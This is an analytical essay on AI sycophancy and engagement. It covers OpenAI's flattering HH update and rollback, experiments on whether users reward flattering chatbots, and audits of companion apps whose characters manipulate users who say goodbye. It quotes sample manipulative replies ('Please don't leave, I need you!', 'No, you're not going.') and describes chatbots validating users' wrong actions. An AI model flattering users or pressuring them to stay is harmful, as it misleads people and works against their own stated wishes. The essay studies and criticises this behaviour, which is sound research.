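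Flattery also has sources other than user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These were small models trained on published datasets, so the results are weak evidence of how strongly live user feedback affects ChatGPT. They suggest, though, that a company can't remove flattery just by ignoring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

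### How HH won its tests

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reconstructs the episode from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, OpenAI was paying close attention to how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. Its engineers had built many candidates for the next update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

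The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that although some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

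OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh good metrics against the impressions of a few colleagues. They went with the metrics, and OpenAI released HH to everyone over 24 and 25 April.

Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

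OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May it published a more specific explanation, which said the update had added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems of this kind even when A/B tests looked good, which means accepting any resulting loss of engagement.

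ChatGPT still flattered users after the rollback. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March and was about to reach 700 million in early August, according to a statement by its head, Nick Turley, quoted by Willison (2025). Dropping HH evidently didn't stop this growth, but the chatbot was still flattering users for most of those months.

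HH was on general release for only a few days, too short to show whether its advantage would have lasted. People who enjoyed the praise at first might have tired of it or stopped trusting it. The angry reaction doesn't settle this, because it came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a small minority. HH's lead in daily returns, and not just in length of use, doesn't settle it either. OpenAI itself judged the version that brought people back to be bad for them, though Raghavan's suggestion that coming back reflects a more considered judgement than staying may be right on average.

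### The "wow" bump in daily users

Schechner and colleagues (2025) made a larger claim about usage in a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. They reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to a method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. One person who worked on the model said that the effect on daily active users was more than statistically significant and called it a "wow" bump.

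Early versions of GPT-4o that had been trained heavily in this way scored little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company put one anonymously on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, it did far better than expected. This suggests that people were responding more to the style of the answers than to the model's intelligence.

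Style includes much more than flattery. Users may choose an answer because it is clearer or better organised, and would defend that choice on reflection. Tests of science and reasoning would miss improvements in everyday tasks such as drafting an email. The "wow" bump refers to the effect of user signals on GPT-4o, which first became ChatGPT's default in May 2024, not to the difference between HH and the version it replaced.

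No one has published the size of either effect, the comparison behind it or the period it covers. Even a published figure for LUPO would overstate what a company loses by being honest, since the company could keep rewarding clear answers while penalising flattering ones.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

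Those A/B tests could also have shown whether usage fell with the less flattering model, but the system card's section on sycophancy doesn't report that result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction, but that the new model also brought "other measurable gains". That statement doesn't show whether satisfaction or usage rose or fell overall.

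Many users disliked the change because they found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Users also objected to losing a familiar product overnight. Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* first recommended that AI companies give people several months to move from one model to another. OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to transfer creative work, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

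OpenAI then tried to restore the warmth without the flattery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, it made GPT-5 less formal and had it use phrases such as "good question" more often. OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. If those tests were sound, part of what users missed was a warm tone that doesn't make the model less honest.

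Warmth and flattery may not be completely separable. "Good question" is a small compliment, and whether it is flattery depends on whether the question was good. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research finding that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Some admirers of GPT-4o were still dissatisfied. One, quoted by Search Engine Journal, called the new manner a surface-level kindness that lacked the old model's ability to read the room.

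### From Code Orange to code red

According to Schechner and colleagues, OpenAI declared a "code orange", one of its colour-coded internal alerts, in the spring of 2025 to deal with sycophancy. In October Turley declared another, this time about growth. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in his message he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

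That month OpenAI was tightening some safeguards and loosening others. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says this cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so it could relax its restrictions. Customers could choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality, and he promised adults erotic conversations.

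The pressure increased in November, when Google released Gemini 3, which overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. On Monday 1 December Altman declared a "code red". AP reported that in a memo he called for work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and delayed other products. Schechner and colleagues add that he wanted staff to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and said the company should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena.

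Altman was returning to the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI said it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety systems. This defence is plausible, since user feedback also contains useful information and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in the same memo Altman asked for the top place on a site where rankings depend on what people prefer at first glance, the kind of judgement that had favoured HH.

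The effort did not bring all the growth OpenAI wanted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites the Journal's finding that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that losing subscribers remained a problem. It is not publicly known whether ChatGPT met the 5% goal for daily users.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and users could adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. Some users protested again, and a few tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's service for software developers.

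Most users could not choose the more flattering model, so the 0.1% does not show that hardly anyone wanted it. Only paying subscribers could select older models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one daily user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Those subscribers also had to pick GPT-4o over the default, and few people change defaults, as Meta found when it let users hide like counts.

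The number of people was not trivial either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The Times had written of hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number of people affected several times higher. Still, even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost only 0.1% of its daily users.

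### What OpenAI publishes about engagement and flattery

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before the release of GPT-5, says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks how often they return, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Ignoring time spent removes one reason to prolong conversations. But HH did well on daily returns, so that measure alone would not have stopped its release.

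OpenAI said in the same post that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It has not published such a measure or any experiment showing how a less flattering chatbot affects returns.

OpenAI's reporting on sycophancy has also become less direct. Unlike the GPT-5 card, the safety chapter of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, has no section on the subject. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, has none either. Both cards instead report how the models behave in long simulated conversations about mental health. The August card also reports that, on emotional reliance, 96.1% of answers from the larger new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI says experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, but it gives no figures from those experiments.

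These tests cover serious harms and might not detect a chatbot that praises a bad business plan. Anthropic has measured sycophancy more directly. In a passage quoted by Willison, it reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

Comparable figures for ChatGPT would matter because many people use it in the same way. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from November 2026. According to an internal document that an employee gave the newspaper, users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. In the document, OpenAI's researchers warned that the chatbot's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

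### Did a safer ChatGPT lose users?

Turley's message in October implies that it did. The head of ChatGPT, who could see its usage data, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and OpenAI then set a target for attracting more users. The HH test result and the "wow" bump fit this reading, and OpenAI's admission that less sycophancy can mean less satisfaction supports it.

But other things changed at the same time. A few weeks after GPT-5 came out, Google released an image generator called Nano Banana, and its Gemini app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Anthropic was gaining business customers. Neither company needed to flatter people more than ChatGPT did to make these gains, and no published evidence shows that users left for a more flattering rival. ChatGPT also kept growing, to more than 800 million weekly users by the end of the year. Its growth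 was slower than OpenAI wanted, but that may be because it already had so many users.

Very attached users probably can't explain a large loss either. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. That figure may be low, because some of the most attached users may already have left or returned to GPT-4o, but even several times that share would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. If OpenAI lost many users by making ChatGPT more honest, most of them must have been people who enjoyed the praise a little and opened the app slightly less often without it. They rarely post complaints, so the backlash is a poor guide to how many there were.

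GPT-5's coldness makes it even harder to isolate what a company loses by being honest. Suppose that 60% of users return each week to a warm, flattering chatbot, 59% to a warm, honest one, and 54% to a cold, honest one. A company that replaced the first with the third would lose 10% of its returning users and might blame honesty for the whole loss, though honesty alone would lose it less than 2% of them. The company could avoid the rest of the loss by making the honest chatbot warmer.

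Flattery probably raised ChatGPT's short-term use, since HH won a randomised test on daily returns and its most visible difference was flattery. The evidence that honesty caused the autumn slowdown is much weaker, because rivals and tone could explain it entirely. OpenAI could separate the effects of tone and honesty by randomly assigning users to versions that differ in one but not the other, and following them for several months. Data from its current personality settings can't separate these effects alone, because people who choose a friendly chatbot may already differ from those who choose a blunt one.

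## Experiments on whether users reward flattery

OpenAI's A/B tests could show how much more often people return to a flattering chatbot, but the company has not published the figures. Outside researchers have published results from smaller experiments. In two sets of experiments, people seeking personal advice favoured a flattering chatbot. In another set, on decisions such as how to invest $1,000, making an ordinary chatbot more flattering slightly reduced people's wish to use it again. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared flattery with very different alternatives.

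### Approval or disapproval in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 800 Americans who remembered a conflict with someone, for example over having excluded that person or interfered in their business. Each participant discussed the conflict over eight rounds of messages with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable.

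Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Those who had talked to the flattering version gave ratings 0.61 points (13%) higher. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. They were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Another 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict posted to a Reddit forum where members judge who is to blame. In each case, the members had blamed the poster. Participants read one AI reply that either agreed with this verdict or defended the poster. Defending the poster again raised the stated likelihood of reusing the AI by 13% and cut willingness to repair the conflict by 28%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people to the final version, published in *Science*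 under the same title. Some of these participants believed that a human had written the reply. Flattery again raised both quality ratings and willingness to return.

The researchers also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether people would return, so approval seems to attract people even when the tone is neutral. But people who read one message about an imaginary quarrel may care less about warmth than the users who missed GPT-4o.

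The 13% is a difference between average ratings, not a 13% increase in use. Its size depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If they had numbered it from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have given an increase of about 16%.

The comparison also exaggerates what companies would lose by making chatbots honest. Some of the 800 users had presumably behaved well, and an honest chatbot would have told them so rather than condemning everyone. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version to compare with. When they tried writing neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

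### A choice of three chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o, labelled only as models A, B and C. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned the user's reasoning. When asked which version they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The rest divided fairly evenly between the other two.

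People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely than the others to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were not significantly more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

Many users would, on reflection, defend feeling understood as a benefit, so preferring flattery is not in itself a lapse of judgement. But two smaller experiments in the paper give some reason for doubt. In one, 228 people rated emotional support and recognition of their strengths as much more important from a close friend or relative than from an AI, but rated practical advice as about equally important from both. In the other, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral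 chatbot. Those who used the flattering one reported receiving more emotional support and recognition, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much practical advice they reported.

Flattery therefore won people over by giving them something they had said they mainly wanted from other people. They may have discovered that they liked getting it from a chatbot too. To find out what they wanted on reflection, the researchers would have had to explain how the chatbots differed and what effects flattery can have, and then ask again.

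Ibrahim and colleagues may have increased the flattering chatbot's lead by the way they made the neutral one. They had GPT-4o write an answer, then used a second request to remove any validating language. This would remove undeserved praise, but also sympathy for someone whose marriage was ending. A company trying to serve users' reflective preferences would probably keep the sympathy.

Even so, the flattering chatbot won only 54.6% of the vote. If one company offered that chatbot and another offered a single honest one that satisfied everyone who had chosen either alternative, the honest company would attract the other 45.4% of users, 17% fewer than its rival. The gap would be larger if some of the people who chose one alternative preferred flattery to the other alternative.

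### Whether the appeal wears off

People might enjoy flattery in a short chat but tire of it later, as I might of a friend who praised every outfit.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment on whether users reward flattery. They recruited 1,400 Americans and gave most of them a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot for 12 conversations about personal matters. Each conversation was about something unwise the user had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that the flattering chatbot's replies would differ clearly from those of the other two.

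Throughout the study, people who used the flattering chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. They also felt better understood, and this difference grew even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family.

They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), but they did not spend less time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take slightly more effort. If that expectation lasts, users could return to the chatbot for reasons they would not endorse.

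The three-week experiment can't serve as a test of retention, because the researchers paid participants and offered a $10 bonus for finishing. About 84% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the versions. The money gave people a good reason to continue even if they disliked their chatbot, and those who loved theirs could not show it by coming back more often.

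### Adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann studied what happens when a chatbot flatters people more than usual. In March 2026, they had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions from a set of 30. These included estimating a tax bill, splitting money between a savings account and a share fund, and deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. Most of the tasks involved real money.

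Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2 before choosing. The economists designed the ordinary version to resemble products such as ChatGPT. For the more flattering version, they added an instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary version was already slanted, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. The additional instruction raised this to 77%. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future task.

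| Measure | Average | Effect of extra flattery | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

On the last measure, the penalty for staying with the ordinary version is about 2.3%, though with sampling error it could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. The effects of flattery are small, and switching to the newer model had nearly four times as large an effect on whether people wanted the same chatbot again.

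Extra flattery probably made the chatbot less useful because it left less room for information. The more flattering version mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often in tasks that had one. The ordinary version improved people's accuracy in those tasks. Across all tasks, it also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82% of the 249 experts the economists surveyed had expected it to push them apart. Extra flattery removed almost all of this convergence.

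### The starting point matters

Cheng and colleagues compared a disapproving chatbot with a flattering one that, they confirmed, endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did. Conlon and Schwardmann started from the usual level of flattery and increased it. Both results could be true of the same people if those people like a moderate amount of flattery best.

Suppose these shares of users would return to four versions of a chatbot:

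| Version | Users who return |
|---|---|
| Always disapproving | 58% |
| Neutral | 63% |
| Ordinary | 66% |
| Extra flattering | 65% |

A researcher who compared the disapproving version with the ordinary one would report a penalty of 12%. Comparing the neutral version with the ordinary one would give a penalty of 4.5%, and comparing the ordinary version with the extra flattering one would give −1.5%.

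None of these versions exactly matches an honest chatbot, which would agree with users who are right and correct those who are wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann also didn't test a chatbot that flattered people less than usual, so their result shows that users don't reward added flattery in these tasks, but not that companies would lose nothing by reducing the usual amount.

### Quarrels and calculations

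People also want different things from advice about a quarrel than from advice about a tax bill. Someone who gets her tax wrong loses money, and flattery doesn't help her, whereas someone who has argued with her sister may want comfort and may never learn that the advice was bad.

Votes by real users support this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examines pairs of answers from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). When users made a debatable factual claim, voters preferred the more agreeable answer 7.8 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. For debatable moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 19.6 points. When moral or interpersonal claims were simply wrong, the gap was 23.4 points, so voters were rewarding agreement where the user most needed correcting.

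That last preference disappeared in another dataset, for which people in five countries compared answers as part of a study of diverse values. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, they preferred the more agreeable answer slightly less often, by 2.3 points. They may have judged the answers more reflectively than people voting on a website. But they were also different people looking at different conversations, so this is only a hint that flattery appeals less on reflection.

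*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found a similar divide in Reddit discussions about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. People with technical questions complained that praise got in the way of the answer, and one startup founder tested the chatbot with deliberately weak ideas, all of which it supported. People who were isolated or dealing with trauma often sought affirmation. The study collected posts by searching for words related to flattery, so it can't show how common either group is among ordinary users.

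The experiments that differ in topic also differ in starting point, so it is impossible to say how much each contributes. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral decisions, but giving a stranger part of $3 is very different from a family quarrel. Testing their ordinary and extra-flattering chatbots on the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied would help separate the two explanations.

### Stated intentions and real choices

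In the experiments on personal advice, people only said what they would do. Such answers can be unreliable, as they were for the employees who planned to save more for retirement and then didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants' choices of chatbot a real but small consequence. For one participant in a hundred, one of these choices determined which chatbot they talked to later for a few minutes. People who asked for a different chatbot also didn't know what they would get instead.

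This incentive can't explain the opposite results, because extra flattery also lowered participants' ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, and those ratings had no consequences.

The length of the experiments doesn't explain the difference either. People favoured flattery in personal conversations both after a few minutes and over three weeks. Nobody has run a weeks-long experiment on whether people find extra flattery in practical tasks more annoying over time or get used to it.

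### Is there a preferred level of flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level beyond which more flattery makes the product less attractive. To see what companies were offering, they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chat products in September 2026.

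Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But about three-quarters of them were less slanted than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less slanted than the extra-flattering one. The economists found no trend towards more sycophancy. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

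One would expect this if companies had found the level of flattery that users like best and stayed there. One would also expect it if they wanted to add flattery but feared another scandal like the one over GPT-4o, or if some were reducing it while others increased it. The comparison gives a little-used model as much weight as ChatGPT's default. The economists rated only first replies about economic decisions, so they would miss flattery that builds up over a long personal conversation.

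OpenAI's own test is harder to reconcile with the idea that users like the usual level of flattery best. Users returned more often to HH than to the version it replaced, even though HH flattered them more. Either they preferred more flattery in everyday use of ChatGPT than in economic decisions, or they returned because of something else that had changed in the update.

Flattery can repel people only if they notice it. In the experiments on quarrels, participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. But in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy easily distinguished a highly sycophantic one from a milder one. A company might therefore lose more users through obvious praise than through subtle agreement, even if the agreement does more harm.

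Users may not have a single preferred level of flattery, because flattery takes several forms. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that researchers use "sycophancy" for agreeing with false claims, praising users too much and holding back criticism. A user could enjoy an enthusiastic tone and still want to hear that her figures are wrong. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes an MIT project that varies the tone and accuracy of answers separately and looks for the level of sycophancy that suits each user. It may find that a nervous new employee benefits from encouragement that would irritate an experienced manager.

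### What this means for the penalty

A company that makes its chatbot less flattering than usual when giving personal advice probably loses some use. People's intention to reuse a flattering chatbot was 13% higher than for one that constantly disapproved. If those ratings translated directly into use, a company that switched from flattery to constant disapproval would lose 11.5% of its use. For practical decisions, a company that refuses to add more flattery appears to lose nothing and may gain slightly.

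How much a company loses overall by making a general assistant honest depends on how people use it. In about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, users seek life advice. If honesty made OpenAI lose a tenth of those conversations and no others, it would lose 1.5% of the total. But a user who leaves because of blunt advice about her marriage may also switch to another chatbot for spreadsheets and holiday planning, which would make the loss larger.

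None of the experiments measured whether people chose to return to a chatbot or what they would pay for it. Participants were paid to take part and could not switch to a rival. A company whose chatbot is rated slightly lower could lose no subscribers because switching is a nuisance, or many if a competitor's chatbot were just as good and a little more pleasant.

A trial registered in May 2026 was designed to come closer to measuring both what users would pay for and what they prefer on reflection. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) planned to have 800 people answer questions and then rate AI answers that agreed or disagreed with theirs. Some would learn the correct answer before rating and others only afterwards, to show how much of the appeal of agreement remains once people know the facts. The economists also planned to ask what participants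 would pay for an AI that matched their ratings. However, the questions cover maths, English usage and facts about American society, and leave out the personal conversations in which flattery seems to attract people most.

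## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

A companion app sells a continuing relationship with an artificial character, so its business depends on personal conversations, where flattery seems to attract people most. A user who types "I'm going to bed" has told the app what she wants. If the character's reply keeps her talking for another ten minutes, her behaviour contradicts that wish. Goodbyes are therefore a good place to look for exploitation.

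### How apps answer a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to chatbots instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. More than half of the longest conversations included a farewell.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character before sending a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of the team judged which were manipulative.

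The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none. It focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

The replies used six tactics, some of them in combination, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

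| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Questioning | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Teaser | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring | The character carries on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% |

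Some of these tactics are much worse than others. The most common was a line like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of politeness. About 8% of the five apps' replies were needy, and about 5% involved restraining the user.

The audit also can't show whether the companies intended any of this. On several apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some users may want a possessive character, much as people enjoy jealous lovers in novels. The audit took place before the end of May 2025, so the apps may have changed since then.

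### Do the tactics work?

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. They then told participants to say goodbye. Jessie either wished them a calm and peaceful day or used one of five tactics from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time after the goodbye | Average messages after the goodbye |
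|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Teaser | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Questioning | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Neediness | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. People sent 3.37 messages after the teaser, more than 14 times the 0.23 they sent after a friendly goodbye, which explains the paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked about as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

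The researchers told these participants when to say goodbye, so they hadn't decided to leave on their own. A paid participant who has set aside the time is easier to delay than someone with a train to catch. But the participants had only just met Jessie, and a user who has talked to the same character every night for a year might find it harder to leave.

### Why 14 times more is a small loss

The 14-fold ratio is so large because people do almost nothing after a friendly goodbye. An honest app therefore wouldn't lose most of its engagement.

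Suppose an honest app's sessions last 20 minutes, including 16 seconds after the goodbye. A second version uses teasers, which stretch those 16 seconds to 96. The penalty for honesty depends on which engagement the company counts:

- Counting only the time after the goodbye, it is 80/96, or 83%.
- Counting the whole session, it is 80/1,280, or about 6%.
- If users say goodbye in only a fifth of sessions, and the app answers 40% of those goodbyes with a teaser, only 8% of sessions become longer. The penalty across all sessions is then about 0.5%.

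The loss is larger when sessions are shorter. If sessions without teasers lasted five minutes and all ended with a goodbye, giving up teasers would reduce total time in the app by 21%.

Even these figures are right only if the extra 80 seconds don't affect anything else. A user who stays up late talking to a character may skip the next morning's conversation, or she may come back sooner because the teaser started a new topic. The experiments ended when participants left the chat, so they can't show either effect.

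### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the first experiment, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the teaser kept people talking. Anger helped explain why all five tactics led people to write more, but it didn't explain the extra time they spent in the chat, probably because annoyed people sent a few quick replies and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects.

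The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% were polite, including one who reassured a needy Jessie that she had "been more than enough". Others were less polite. One person, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, asked, "Are you threatening me?" A company that measures engagement by counting messages would count replies like this as successes.

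The teaser is harder to judge, because someone who stays to hear one more thing may be glad they did. In the second experiment, the teaser raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not raise enjoyment. However, the enjoyment questions measured whether people expected continuing to be fun, not whether the extra conversation was worth their time. Researchers could find out whether the teaser exploits people by asking them the next day whether they were glad they stayed, or by asking them in advance whether they want a character to use it.

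### What the tactics cost the company

In a third experiment, 1,137 American adults read a short exchange from an invented companion app. A user said she was leaving, and the character answered with either a neutral "Okay. That's all for now" or one of the five tactics. Participants then gave ratings from 0 to 100.

| Reply | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
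|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |
| Neediness | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Questioning | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Too soon | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Teaser | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |

Restraint and neediness made people significantly more hostile on every measure. The teaser had no significant effect on any measure, even though it had kept people talking the longest.

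The legal ratings are weak evidence. Participants gave the company 58 points for liability even when the character had said nothing objectionable, so many may not have understood it as a legal question. The ratings of whether people would leave are only stated intentions, and the participants may never have used a companion app.

Still, the results suggest that the performance penalty differs between tactics. An app that stops its characters from begging users to stay or grabbing them probably loses little, and may gain if fewer people quit. In the hypothetical app above, where teasers added 0.5% to total time, a tactic that added as much but drove away 1% of users would leave the company worse off. An app that gives up teasers loses some of the time users spend in it and, on this evidence, gains nothing.

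The audit found more neediness than teasers. Companies that had carefully optimised their apps' replies to goodbyes would use teasers most and neediness least. I therefore think that many of these replies imitate clingy characters in fiction, and that nobody at the company chose them for their effect on engagement.

A company that starts optimising could therefore become more manipulative in ways that users find harder to notice. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advises apps to consider dropping these tactics, or at least using only some of them. He later told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at recognising the teaser as manipulation, and that regulators might want to decide which hidden tactics are acceptable. However, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the research,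 curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they sense an intention to manipulate them.

### Coaxing throughout the conversation

A character can keep someone talking before they try to say goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of companion apps described characters that ended every message with a question. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, and talking about it made him feel better. He could have stopped there, but the character asked whether he felt warmth or relief and said it had "all the time for you". When another user left for school, his companion said it wanted to hear about his day that night.

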